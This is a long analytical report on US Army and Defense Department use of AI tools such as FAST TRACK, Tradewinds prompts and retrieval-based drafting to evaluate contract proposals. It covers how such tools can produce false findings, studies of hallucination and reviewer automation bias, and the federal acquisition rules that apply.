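No public account names the AI tool, if any, that the Army used at White Sands. But US Special Operations Command has told bidders it may use AI to look for weaknesses in their proposals, and Army contracting staff have publicly described a tool that drafts findings.

### What agencies tell bidders

Special Operations Command made its disclosure in solicitation H9240026RE001. The command wanted several small businesses to supply staff and expert services, according to *SOFGSD DRAFT CANCELLED*, Sweetspot's commercial listing of the earlier draft. The Commerce Department's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR) Appendix* (2026), a collection of sample clauses for contracting officers, reproduces the AI clause.

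Under the clause, officials may use AI to summarize proposals, check them against the solicitation's requirements, and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk." Government personnel alone make "all final evaluation judgements" and choose the winners. The command also promises not to send proposals to outside systems without appropriate safeguards and authorizations.

An official could make the "final" judgment by reading the whole proposal, forming a view and then using the tool as a check, or by starting from the tool's list of weaknesses, finding them plausible and signing. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* objects to the third task in particular, because strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for a best-value award. At White Sands, for example, Southwest Range won on its strengths.

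The same clause contains the sentence "Any generated report data is not saved." It is in a paragraph about protecting bidders' confidential information, so the command probably meant to reassure companies that the tool would not keep their trade secrets. But deleting the output destroys the most direct evidence of what the tool contributed. If an evaluator copies a weakness from the tool's report into the board's report, there is no record of where it came from. Burr & Forman asks how a losing bidder could then test the tool's work in court. TRAX complained of a similar gap in the White Sands records.

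The clause does not define "report data." The term could mean only the copy inside the tool, in which case officials could still file the output elsewhere.

Washington Technology reported that the department had disclosed AI assistance in several recent solicitations, but did not name them. *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements* (Urbaniak, 2026) reported that an Army team at Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois added its disclosure to a solicitation days before the closing date so that it could use a tool called FAST TRACK. The team's director, Jennifer Barker, said "we knew little about the new system," but a critical program had fallen behind schedule.

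By then the bidders had presumably written most of their proposals. With more notice, a careful company might have answered each question in full under its own heading so that software would not pick up the answer from somewhere else. TRAX says the mirroring weakness resulted from the board making that kind of mix-up.

Most of the clauses in the Commerce Department's collection deal with AI use by bidders. In one, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration refuses to consider firms unless they state that they wrote their submissions without AI. The Special Operations Command clause is the only sample under the heading "Government Use." The collection isn't a survey, and readers are invited to send more examples, so the single sample is weak evidence of how many such clauses exist.

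### Four kinds of task

"Using AI to evaluate bids" can mean at least four different things:

- *Checking for missing parts.* Did the bidder attach a résumé for each key person? The answer is yes or no, and an official can verify it in a minute.
- *Summarizing.* The tool turns 70 pages on staffing into two. An evaluator can compare the summary with the original, but the usual reason for wanting a summary is to avoid reading the original closely.
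- *Drafting findings.* The tool picks out a feature of the proposal, calls it a strength or a weakness and explains why. The mirroring weakness was a finding of this kind, whoever drafted it.
- *Scoring.* The tool recommends a rating, such as blue for a technical factor or Substantial Confidence for past performance.

George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) mainly distinguishes between compliance checkers that follow fixed rules and generative tools that recommend findings. It argues that tools need more explanation and oversight as they get closer to subjective analysis. One of the simpler tools, the Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA), automates part of an existing process for deciding whether a company is fit to hold a contract, but the contracting officer still makes the decision.

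The distinction between checking compliance and judging quality is useful but not always easy to apply. "Is there a staffing plan?" is a compliance question, while "does the plan adequately explain how the bidder will realign incumbent personnel?" requires judgment. A summary can also distort an evaluation before anyone drafts a finding. Suppose a tool summarized TRAX's approach to realignment as "mirrors the range's organizational structure," and an evaluator relied on it when writing the weakness. The agency could then accurately state that AI had only summarized proposals and that a person had written every finding, even though the AI summary had influenced the result.

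### FAST TRACK

The Army tool closest to what TRAX alleged is FAST TRACK, short for Fostering Acquisition Streamlining through Technology, Rapid Automation, and Contracting Knowledge. Charles Gram and Thomas Phillips, two officials at the Army's Detroit Arsenal contracting center, developed it with headquarters staff. *S3COE team adopts FAST TRACK tool for better source selection efficiency* (Urbaniak, 2025) reported that it went from concept to prototype in six weeks.

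FAST TRACK compares the solicitation with the proposals and lists strengths, weaknesses, "opportunities" and "observations" for each proposal. Evaluators can verify or change the items and ask the tool to expand on them. The tool then produces a write-up that they use to prepare the evaluation report. *Accelerating the Edge* (Groom, 2025), an official review of the Army Contracting Command's year, described the output as data and draft findings.

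Urbaniak wrote that evaluators can independently verify the tool's findings, which does not mean they are required to. The article does not specify when evaluators first see the tool's list. If they all start from that list instead of reading the bids independently, their later consensus is weaker evidence that the findings are right.

The tool's categories don't quite match the official ones either. The department's procedures don't define "opportunity" or "observation" as findings, and they distinguish strengths from significant strengths. Someone has to decide which strengths are significant, and that decision can matter a great deal, as it did at White Sands.

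It is not clear what kind of AI FAST TRACK uses. Kelly Herlein, an analyst on the Rock Island team, described it as a closed system and "not a language learning module." That isn't a standard term and may be a garbled version of "large language model." If so, the description is a little surprising, because discussing a finding with a user and then writing it up is what language models do. "Closed" probably means that the tool does not send proposals to a public service, which protects the bidders' secrets but doesn't make the findings more accurate.

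Gram and Phillips demonstrated FAST TRACK at Rock Island on July 23, 2025, one week after proposals for White Sands were due. The Army Contracting Command therefore already had a tool that drafted findings. That makes AI drafting at White Sands somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that the White Sands board used FAST TRACK, and the published accounts of the tool name other users.

### General chatbots and ready-made prompts

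Evaluators can get AI help from a general chatbot as well as from a specialized tool. The U.S. Army's *Catalyzing Change* describes a directive to adopt CamoGPT, a generative AI tool, across the Army Contracting Command. The user of a general chatbot decides what to enter and what to ask for, and may be the only person who sees the answer before it goes into a report.

The Defense Department also suggests AI prompts to its staff. Tradewinds' *AI Acquisition Playground*, a website with disclaimers from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, offers 79 prompts for acquisition work. Some are for NIPRGPT, a chatbot that department staff can use on unclassified material. Several of the 79 deal directly with choosing a contractor.

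With one prompt, the user supplies a bidder's references and official performance data and asks for a draft report on how recent, relevant and good the earlier work was. The report must end with a recommended confidence rating and a paragraph justifying it. With another prompt, the user requests a side-by-side comparison of the bidders' ratings, strengths, weaknesses and prices to support the tradeoff discussion.

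A third prompt helps an official write the performance reports that agencies keep on their contractors. The official fills in the rating first, and the chatbot drafts a narrative to justify it. Evaluators in later competitions use these reports to judge past performance, so AI could draft both a contractor's report and, some years later, the assessment of that report.

Another prompt is for checking the evaluators' own work. The user pastes in the announced evaluation factors and the evaluation narrative, and the chatbot looks for unstated criteria, logical inconsistencies and other problems. This could be valuable, but it probably wouldn't have caught the mirroring error, because the prompt doesn't include the bidder's proposal and a criticism of something TRAX never proposed can still fit the announced factors.

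Under the site's rules, users may enter evaluation consensus reports only in systems approved at "IL5+," a security level for government cloud services. The office disclaims liability and leaves users responsible for following the law. Only some prompts include instructions to check the output. A long prompt for preparing price negotiations forbids the chatbot to invent costs or citations and tells the contracting officer to validate every figure. The past-performance prompt asks for objective, evidence-based output but doesn't tell the user to check it.

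These are the uses in bid evaluation that official documents describe in some detail:

| Office and tool | Task | What goes in | What comes out | Review and stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command, unnamed tool | Compliance checks, summaries, possible findings | Proposals and the solicitation | Report data that is "not saved" | Officials make final judgments; safeguards for outside systems |
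| Army Contracting Command, FAST TRACK | Drafting findings | Solicitation and proposals | Draft findings and a write-up | Evaluators can verify and change the findings |
| Tradewinds, past-performance prompt | Drafting and scoring | References and performance data | Draft report with a recommended rating | Approved systems for consensus reports; user is responsible |
| Tradewinds, compliance prompt | Checking the evaluators' write-up | Evaluation factors and narrative | List of problems and corrections | Approved systems for consensus reports; user is responsible |

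Much of the department's other AI work in contracting supports tasks other than evaluating bids. In 2025, the Army and the Air Force held a contest for contracting uses of AI that drew 225 entries. According to the U.S. Army's *Game On*, the Army's top submissions were for generating routine determination documents, tracking the closeout of old contracts and summarizing performance requirements. The U.S. Army's *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* describes Army MAX, which helps units enter their requirements before the Army publishes a solicitation. An office that uses AI in contracting may therefore not use it to read proposals.

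An Army tool called #CalibrateAI addressed the problem TRAX alleged more directly. An Army spokesperson told NTSA, a training and simulation trade association, that the tool would cite all its sources and indicate when an answer might be a hallucination. If a finding had cited the relevant page of TRAX's proposal, an evaluator could have checked whether the passage on mirroring was about realigning staff.

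### Why offices want these tools

Officials most often cite speed as their reason for using AI. The Army Contracting Command (2025) called its contracting process "largely manual" in a notice asking companies for ways to automate it. Writing from the command's Detroit center, Jewell (2026) said in *AI in Contracting* that leaders constantly ask contracting staff to shorten their timelines, and that doing the same work faster brings stress and poorer products. He argued that if AI helps staff get through hundreds of pages of proposals sooner, they can spend the time saved on better evaluations. He suggested using it to summarize proposals, help narrow the field and draft narratives, with a professional finishing documents that are 70 to 90 percent complete.

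Jewell also warned that language models can hallucinate, so users must check their output. If a document is 90 percent right, users cannot tell which tenth is wrong without checking, which may require most of the reading the tool was supposed to save them.

The Army also hopes for fairer and more accurate evaluations. In *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the Army offered small businesses up to $2 million each to develop a tool over 18 months, with a first working version due 30 days after the award. It said that evaluators vary in experience, treat bidders inconsistently and stray from the announced criteria, and it called current processes "heavily error-prone" because of inexperience, mistakes and fatigue. It expected the software to lead to fewer successful protests.

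This is a reasonable argument for AI, and the January dispute between TRAX and Southwest Range supports it. Several groups of officials overlooked the passage on lost government property that their own evaluators had copied out. A tool that compared the board's summary with the material beneath it might well have flagged the passage. Using AI this way would be safer than asking it to produce new criticisms of a proposal, because an official could identify a false alarm with a few minutes of checking.

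Staffing and the number of proposals add to the pressure to automate. McCreary and Stock (2026), in *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward*, reported that Army leaders had discussed how the Deferred Resignation Program, a federal effort to reduce staff, was affecting a contracting workforce of more than 8,000. They did not report how many people had left. Bidders can also use AI to write proposals cheaply. The Commerce Department's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies reported a 40 percent increase in proposals, nearly 90 percent of them noncompliant. Many weak bids are a good reason to automate the first screening, but they don't explain much about White Sands, where the Army received three proposals on time.

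### How much time the tools save

The published figures are mostly goals or estimates, or they apply to work other than evaluating bids. The most striking comes from the U.S. Army, which reported that staff using an AI tool could spend hours, or even minutes, rather than weeks preparing the documents that describe what the Army wants to buy. That figure doesn't apply to evaluating bidders' proposals. Staff at three contracting centers began testing prototypes of such tools in January 2026.

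McCreary and Stock reported that a planned system called ATLAS aims to save at least 40 percent of the time spent on each contract. They also credited an Army automation team with avoiding more than $30 million in costs a year, but did not explain the calculation. Jewell illustrated what simple automation can do across a large workforce with the example of a task falling from 30 minutes to 5.

Urbaniak reported that FAST TRACK significantly decreases evaluation time and that the Army continuously collects and evaluates metrics on its use, but the article gives no figures. Barker called FAST TRACK a "huge success" for getting the Rock Island team back on schedule. However, the team had also shortened its evaluation criteria, replaced written technical proposals with oral presentations and limited the number of evaluators, all of which should save time without AI.

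Any measurement of the time saved would also have to include the time people spend checking. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an evaluator normally takes 30 hours to read a long proposal and 10 hours to write 20 findings. If a tool drafts the findings, and the evaluator still reads everything and then spends 15 minutes checking each draft, the work takes 35 hours instead of 40, a saving of about 12 percent. An evaluator who only checks the drafts would finish in 5 hours, saving nearly 88 percent, but would probably miss any strength the tool had overlooked, because no draft would mention it. An office that reports a very large saving should therefore also explain what its evaluators have stopped doing.

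### Whether use is increasing

The Defense Department's use of AI to evaluate bids has very likely grown since early 2025, from a starting point near zero. At that time, the Army was advertising for a source selection tool and described Microsoft Word and Excel as the traditional way of doing the work. FAST TRACK was live at Rock Island by September, and Special Operations Command had included AI in a solicitation by the following spring.

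It is hard to tell how widely the department uses AI to evaluate bids. Special Operations Command wrote that it *may* use AI, which allows its officials to use it but doesn't require them to. More disclosures could mean that more evaluators are using AI, or just that agency lawyers have started to recommend a disclosure clause. The National Law Review warns that staff may also use AI in evaluations when the solicitation never mentioned it. Federal agencies must report certain AI uses that they class as "high-impact," but Washington Technology reported concerns that few civilian agencies were reporting bid evaluation that way.

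None of these sources shows how the tools affect awards. To find out, an agency would need to count the competitions in which a tool drafted findings, then record how many drafts the evaluators kept, changed or deleted, and why. If the Army's FAST TRACK metrics include those counts, the Army may already have part of the answer. But a low deletion rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody had checked them.

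## How a language model can produce a false finding and why reviewers may miss it

A tool that drafts findings can report a false weakness based on a sentence the bidder actually wrote, partly because proposals are long. Language models process text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and every model has a limit on how many it can take in at once. George Mason University describes a hypothetical competition with twenty proposals of several hundred pages each. At 500 words a page, a single 300-page proposal comes to about 200,000 tokens. Some models can take in that much, but many tools search the proposal first and give the model only the passages that seem relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

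Suppose a solicitation asks how each bidder will staff night tests. On page 18 of an invented proposal, the company writes, "Twelve technicians will cover the night shift." On page 41, under the heading "Range closures," it writes, "Two technicians will cover the night shift." An evaluator asks a tool to assess the staffing plan, and the tool goes through four steps:

1. It splits the proposal into short passages.
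2. It converts each passage and the evaluator's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the passages that are closest to the question.
3. It puts those passages into a prompt, together with the evaluation criteria and an instruction to list strengths and weaknesses.
4. The model drafts a finding and cites a page.

The draft reads: "Weakness: The bidder proposes only two technicians for the night shift, which increases the risk of delayed tests (p. 41)." The number and page are right, but the finding is false because the bidder offered two technicians only for nights when the range is closed.

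### What can fail at each step

A false finding may start with how a document is split into passages. The basic setup in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits contracts and privacy policies into passages of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. If a split falls between the heading "Range closures" and the sentence below it, nothing in the second passage shows that the two technicians are for closures.

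The search can also miss page 18, leaving the model with no sign that the company offered twelve technicians. A better model would not help. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, likewise says that no model can produce a correct answer if the search does not retrieve the relevant provision. When the search misses a passage, the bidder can also receive a weakness for omitting something it included.

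The tool may even retrieve another bidder's text. When Reuter and colleagues searched a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. In one example, the system was asked about a company called Evelozcity and returned the title of an agreement from ROI Corporation. Adding a 150-character summary of the source document to every passage roughly halved such mismatches across their tests. Proposals for the same contract are also similar because bidders answer the same questions under the same headings. But the error rate would be far lower than 95% in a competition with three proposals, and a tool can largely avoid the problem by searching one bidder's files at a time.

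The prompt is another source of error, because asking for weaknesses implies that there are some. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked AI models for up to five criticisms of each of 82 scientific papers. Every AI review contained at least two, although the models could have offered none. This doesn't show that the models invented any, since most papers have flaws. But models do favor certain criticisms. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted reviewers' criticisms into 14 themes and found that AI reviews were particularly likely to criticize weak comparisons with earlier methods. An equivalent for bids might be "the plan lacks detail on risk mitigation," which a tool could say about almost any proposal.

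Telling the model not to make things up helps, but it can also cause omissions. In tests reported in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), most models given such instructions almost never invented information, but one of them, ChatGPT-5-mini, achieved this partly by refusing to answer questions whose answers were in the text. If a tool reports that it found no night staffing plan when the proposal contains one, a hurried evaluator might record that as a weakness too.

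The citation may also be misleading. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a cited document supports a statement and whether the model relied on that document to write it. In their experiment, the model had not relied on the cited document in up to 57% of citations. A model may write what it would have written anyway and then attach a source that fits. For instance, a tool could produce a stock criticism about thin night crews and attach page 41 to it. The evaluator would still know where to look, but not how the tool arrived at the weakness.

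TRAX told GAO that the word "mirroring" came from another section. If a tool did produce the mistaken White Sands weakness, this account fits best with the tool having split the text badly or missed a passage.

### How often models misreport a document

Misreporting a supplied document is a different error from giving a wrong answer from memory. Tests such as AA-Omniscience measure the second error by asking models for facts without giving them a source. A model that guesses at obscure facts may still report a proposal accurately, so a poor score on such a test is weak evidence that the model would misreport bids.

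Tests that supply documents are more relevant but also limited. In one test from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), models write long answers based on a document. Its designers told question writers to avoid questions that needed expert knowledge or logical reasoning, so a model could do well on the test and still be unable to tell a considerable advantage from a trivial one.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, generated the documents from a database of known facts so that a program could check every answer. Some were trap questions about things the documents never mentioned. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, most other leading models to 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%. Roig also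 tested eleven of the models with 200,000 tokens, about the length of the 300-page proposal, and all of them invented answers more than 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to about 70%.

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions about facts in a single document but made up answers to about half of the trap questions. An office that tests a tool only by asking it to find things in a proposal would miss this problem. Changing the model's temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into its answers, is not an easy fix. Models invented less at a higher setting in 53% of Roig's comparisons, although many users set the temperature to zero when they want facts.

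AI models made fewer false claims than people did in *Sem-Detect* (2026), a study of peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on one another's papers. Human reviews contained an average of 0.32 false claims each, while the averages for AI models ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. In Roig's test, versions of those two models had invented answers to at least 6% and 20% of the trap questions, respectively. The results are compatible because a reviewer can choose what to write about, and *Sem-Detect* suggests that the models may have made fewer errors by keeping to cautious, superficial comments. Evaluating a bid falls somewhere between the two tasks, since the tool has to comment on every criterion, including any that the bidder answered badly or in an unexpected place.

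Kim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers submitted to *Nature* and its sister journals. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
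| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in thirteen from the best human reviewers and one in five from the worst. The scientists had to judge correctness and clarity together, so some of the criticisms counted as wrong were only unclear. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more likely to be important than those of the best human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. A tool like this could therefore help an evaluation board find real weaknesses that its members had overlooked.

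Three problems caused most of the AI errors: poor knowledge of a field's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and their supplementary files, and exaggerating minor issues. The median paper had 8,500 words, far fewer than a large proposal, so losing track could be a bigger problem with bids. AI criticisms that something is missing deserve particular suspicion. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 AI criticisms that had no match in a reference list of each paper's limitations. The researchers judged 67 valid or plausible and 13 plainly wrong, including complaints about missing comparisons that were in supplementary tables.

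Newer models have since replaced those in the table, and they probably make fewer mistakes. But the White Sands evaluation was over by February 2026, so any tool the Army used would have relied on models about as old as these, or older.

### Tests closer to procurement

Researchers have published very few tests on real bids. In *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026) tested software on 200 documents from a German university's purchases, 35% of which were valid offers. The software had to tell the valid offers from everything else, which is closer to checking for missing parts than to finding weaknesses. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, built a prototype for evaluating proposals and tried it with four evaluators. The evaluators found the output generally in line with their expectations, rated their satisfaction 4 out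 of 6 and asked for better accuracy. Four people's impressions can't establish an error rate, and an evaluator who finds a draft in line with expectations may not have checked it against the proposal.

A language model can grade too generously. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had AI models take the written exam for the body that hears Polish procurement appeals, then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, grade the answers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o scored every answer higher than the human examining committee had. It gave the best answer 90 points and a much worse one 85, and largely missed the legal and logical flaws the committee had pointed out. A model that evaluated bids this way would credit them with strengths they didn't deserve.

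Another test had better results. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee runs a neutron source that scientists apply to use. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) compared AI and human rankings of past applications for three of its instruments. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The models were also no worse than people at identifying proposals with high publication potential, at less than a hundredth of the cost. This is a better test than agreement alone because publications are a result outside the reviewers' opinions. A similar test for the Army might compare the findings on winning bids with how the contractors later performed.

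### Consistency across repeated runs

Bidders are entitled to equal treatment, so it matters whether a tool would reach the same judgment twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when a model acted as a judge, its judgments matched 86% of the time across repeated trials at a temperature of 1.0. Judgments from different models matched 76% of the time. The first figure is comparable to some reported levels of human agreement, while the second is below the better human results from controlled studies. The models also tended to favor whichever answer came first, so an evaluator who asks a tool to compare two proposals would be sensible to ask again with the order reversed.

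Consistent answers can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore had two small models score each piece of text three times, and measured the stability of the scores separately from their agreement with human ratings. In the night-shift example, if the software always cuts the proposal between the heading and the sentence, it will probably report the same false weakness on every run. Getting the same answer five times would not help an evaluator work out what the bidder meant.

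### How reliable human evaluators are

Without AI, a person would write the draft, and human evaluators often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2. Kim and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which the organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

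Most of this disagreement is probably about quality, where there may be no single right answer, while the number of technicians a company offered for the night shift is a matter of fact. But people get facts wrong too, as the false claims in human peer reviews show, and checking does not always settle whether a criticism is right. When two scientists in Kim's study independently rated the same 908 criticisms, they agreed about 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct.

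Human reviewers have the advantage, as a group, of seldom repeating one another. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms were the same in about 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from humans. These figures include both correct and incorrect criticisms, so they don't directly measure shared mistakes, but they are another reason for evaluators not to start from the same draft.

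### Why a reviewer may approve a false draft

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often the advice misled them, but it made their errors larger.

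*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. People switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of cases in one group and 9.0% in the other.

These percentages do not mean that reviewers catch 91% or more of false findings. The 560 pathology assessments include cases in which the AI was right and there was nothing to catch. More importantly, participants in both experiments formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, while an evaluator who starts with the AI's draft has no earlier judgment to defend.

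The evidence is also mixed on how much automation bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in the result. All four studies without it used experts on tasks that fit their work, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. Army evaluators are closer to those experts, which is a reason for some optimism, but they may also be tired, behind schedule and evaluating work they do not do themselves.

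The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI. A tool that lets an evaluator accept a weakness with one click but requires a written reason to delete it would encourage evaluators to leave false weaknesses in place.

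### Which checks catch more errors

Consider three ways of checking the false weakness about night staffing:

- *Searching for the quoted words.* The evaluator finds "Two technicians will cover the night shift" on page 41 and approves the weakness.
- *Reading the cited section.* The evaluator sees the heading "Range closures" and realizes that the sentence does not describe normal nights.
- *Reading the whole proposal before seeing the draft.* The evaluator already knows about the twelve technicians and is likely to find the weakness odd at once.

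The third takes the most time. None of the experiments above compared evaluators who read first with those who started from a draft, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

An agency could also have a second AI tool check the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and each additional system would probably raise more of them.

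AI checkers may be weaker at spotting text in the wrong place. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers took a table of information from ten documents and deliberately swapped entries between columns and between documents, which left 40 cells wrong. When asked to check the table, the model reported all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them. The researchers also inserted four random passages. The model caught one and approved the other three, and for two of those it cited pages that the text had not come from. These errors resemble a sentence about range closures appearing in a finding about normal staffing. Newer models may do better, but an agency should test a checker on misplaced sentences before relying on it to find them.

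### How many errors get through

A small error rate can still leave a substantial chance that a false finding reaches the selection official. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tool drafts 60 findings across all the proposals in a competition and that 3% of them have no support in the proposals. That makes 1.8 false findings on average. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 0.36 remain:

**60 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.36**

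Each draft has a 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 chance of being false and getting through. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

**1 − (1 − 0.006)^60 ≈ 30%**

This is lower than 36% because some competitions would have two or more surviving errors. The table shows the result for other catch rates, and for tools that make fewer or more mistakes:

| Share of false findings caught | Errors left on average, if 3% are unsupported | Chance of at least one, if 1% are unsupported | If 3% | If 15% |
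|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 45% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 26% | 60% | 99% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 11% | 30% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 6% | 16% | 60% |
| 95% | 0.09 | 3% | 9% | 36% |

The 15% column is close to the share of incorrect criticisms from the AI reviewers in Kim's study. That rate is probably too high for plain misstatements of fact, since some of those criticisms were unclear or debatable.

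The same arithmetic applies to findings that people write. Suppose evaluators working without AI make unsupported findings 1% of the time, and their colleagues check casually and catch half of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 26%. With a tool that makes three times as many errors, the chance would be 16% if reviewers caught 90% of them, but 60% if they caught only half.

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors independently will together catch 96%, which reduces the chance from 30% to about 7%. If the second reviewer reads only the draft the first approved, and both just search for the quoted words, they will tend to miss the same errors and the chance will stay close to 30%.

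The tool's errors may not be independent either. One lost heading could cause several false findings about the same section. If false findings always came in groups of three, and reviewers caught or missed each group together, the average number left after review would still be 0.36. But the chance that any were left would fall to about 11%, and a competition with one false finding left would have three. An evaluation board that discovers a misplaced sentence in a tool's drafts should therefore recheck the other findings that cite the same section.

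## Which rules govern AI in bid evaluation

No federal acquisition rule specifies how much an agency may use AI to evaluate bids. Federal News Network reported that procurement rules establish who has authority to decide, but not how much of the work a tool may do first. A losing bidder therefore can't cite a ban on AI-drafted findings. But the general rules on how officials must judge proposals still apply when an evaluator uses a chatbot.

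### Rules that apply with or without AI

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.305 Proposal evaluation*, an agency must evaluate proposals solely on the factors and subfactors in the solicitation. An AI tool could easily lead an evaluator to break this rule. For example, an agency might ask how a bidder will recruit technicians, and the tool might list the lack of a remote-work plan as a weakness. If the evaluator keeps that weakness, the agency has marked the bidder down for something the solicitation didn't ask for.

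According to Wifcon's *FAR 15.305 (a)*, a collection of GAO rulings, an agency may consider points that the solicitation does not list if the stated criteria reasonably and logically encompass them. David Timm (2026), in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, describes a recent case in which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration chose a company whose price was 15% higher, partly because the company planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found that this use was connected closely enough to them. An agency could defend some of an AI tool's unexpected criticisms in the same way. That argument would not work for the mirroring weakness, because the Army had asked about realigning staff and the problem was that the board criticized something TRAX had not proposed.

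Section 15.305 also requires the agency to document each proposal's relative strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks in the contract file. Ordinary weaknesses belong there too, because the department defines a weakness as a flaw that increases risk. The agency does not have to record who or what first wrote a finding. The Army could therefore have met this standard and still left TRAX unable to tell whether a person or a tool had identified Southwest Range's strengths.

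The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.308 Source selection decision* requires the selection official's decision to represent that official's "independent judgment," though the official may use reports and analyses prepared by others. The official must document the reasons for any tradeoff but does not have to quantify it. Timm cites this section for a broader rule that human evaluators must exercise independent and documented judgment, but the text covers only the selection official, not the members of the evaluation board.

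Two other parts of the regulation limit the work agencies can give contractors. Subpart 7.5 (headings in *Part 7*, the law firm Schwabe's 2025 markup of the rules) bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. These include voting on a source selection board and awarding contracts. Technical evaluation of proposals is on a separate list of work that may come close to being inherently governmental, depending on how the contractor does it. Under part 37, an agency generally may not pay contractors to evaluate proposals for a new contract if trained government staff are readily available.

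These limits don't fit software well. Section 15.305 describes the part 37 limit as a restriction on "support contractor personnel," which suggests it covers people rather than programs. An agency that licenses a tool and has its own employees run it probably complies. Compliance would be more doubtful if the vendor's staff wrote the prompts for a particular competition or corrected the tool's findings before officials saw them.

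The Procurement Integrity Act prohibits officials from knowingly disclosing, without authorization, a bidder's proposal information before the award. An evaluator who pastes a staffing plan into a public chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot, which could well count as disclosure. Timm worries about this kind of "shadow AI," or tools employees use without their agency's approval. However, a leak would not show that any finding was wrong, and a tool on a secure government network can still misread a proposal.

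### Which text applied at White Sands

The government began rewriting the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025, during the White Sands competition. *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2*, a notice from the Department of Health and Human Services, gives the dates when the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, issued its model text for part 15. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists when that department adopted each part.

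| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | The Army publishes the White Sands solicitation |
| September 18–30, 2025 | The FAR Council issues model text for several parts, including 15 and 37 |
| December 18, 2025 | The Defense Department issues its deviations for parts 3 (which covers procurement integrity), 7 and 37 |
| February 2026 | The Defense Department announces the White Sands award |
| March 16, 2026 | The department's contracting officers must start using the new part 15 |

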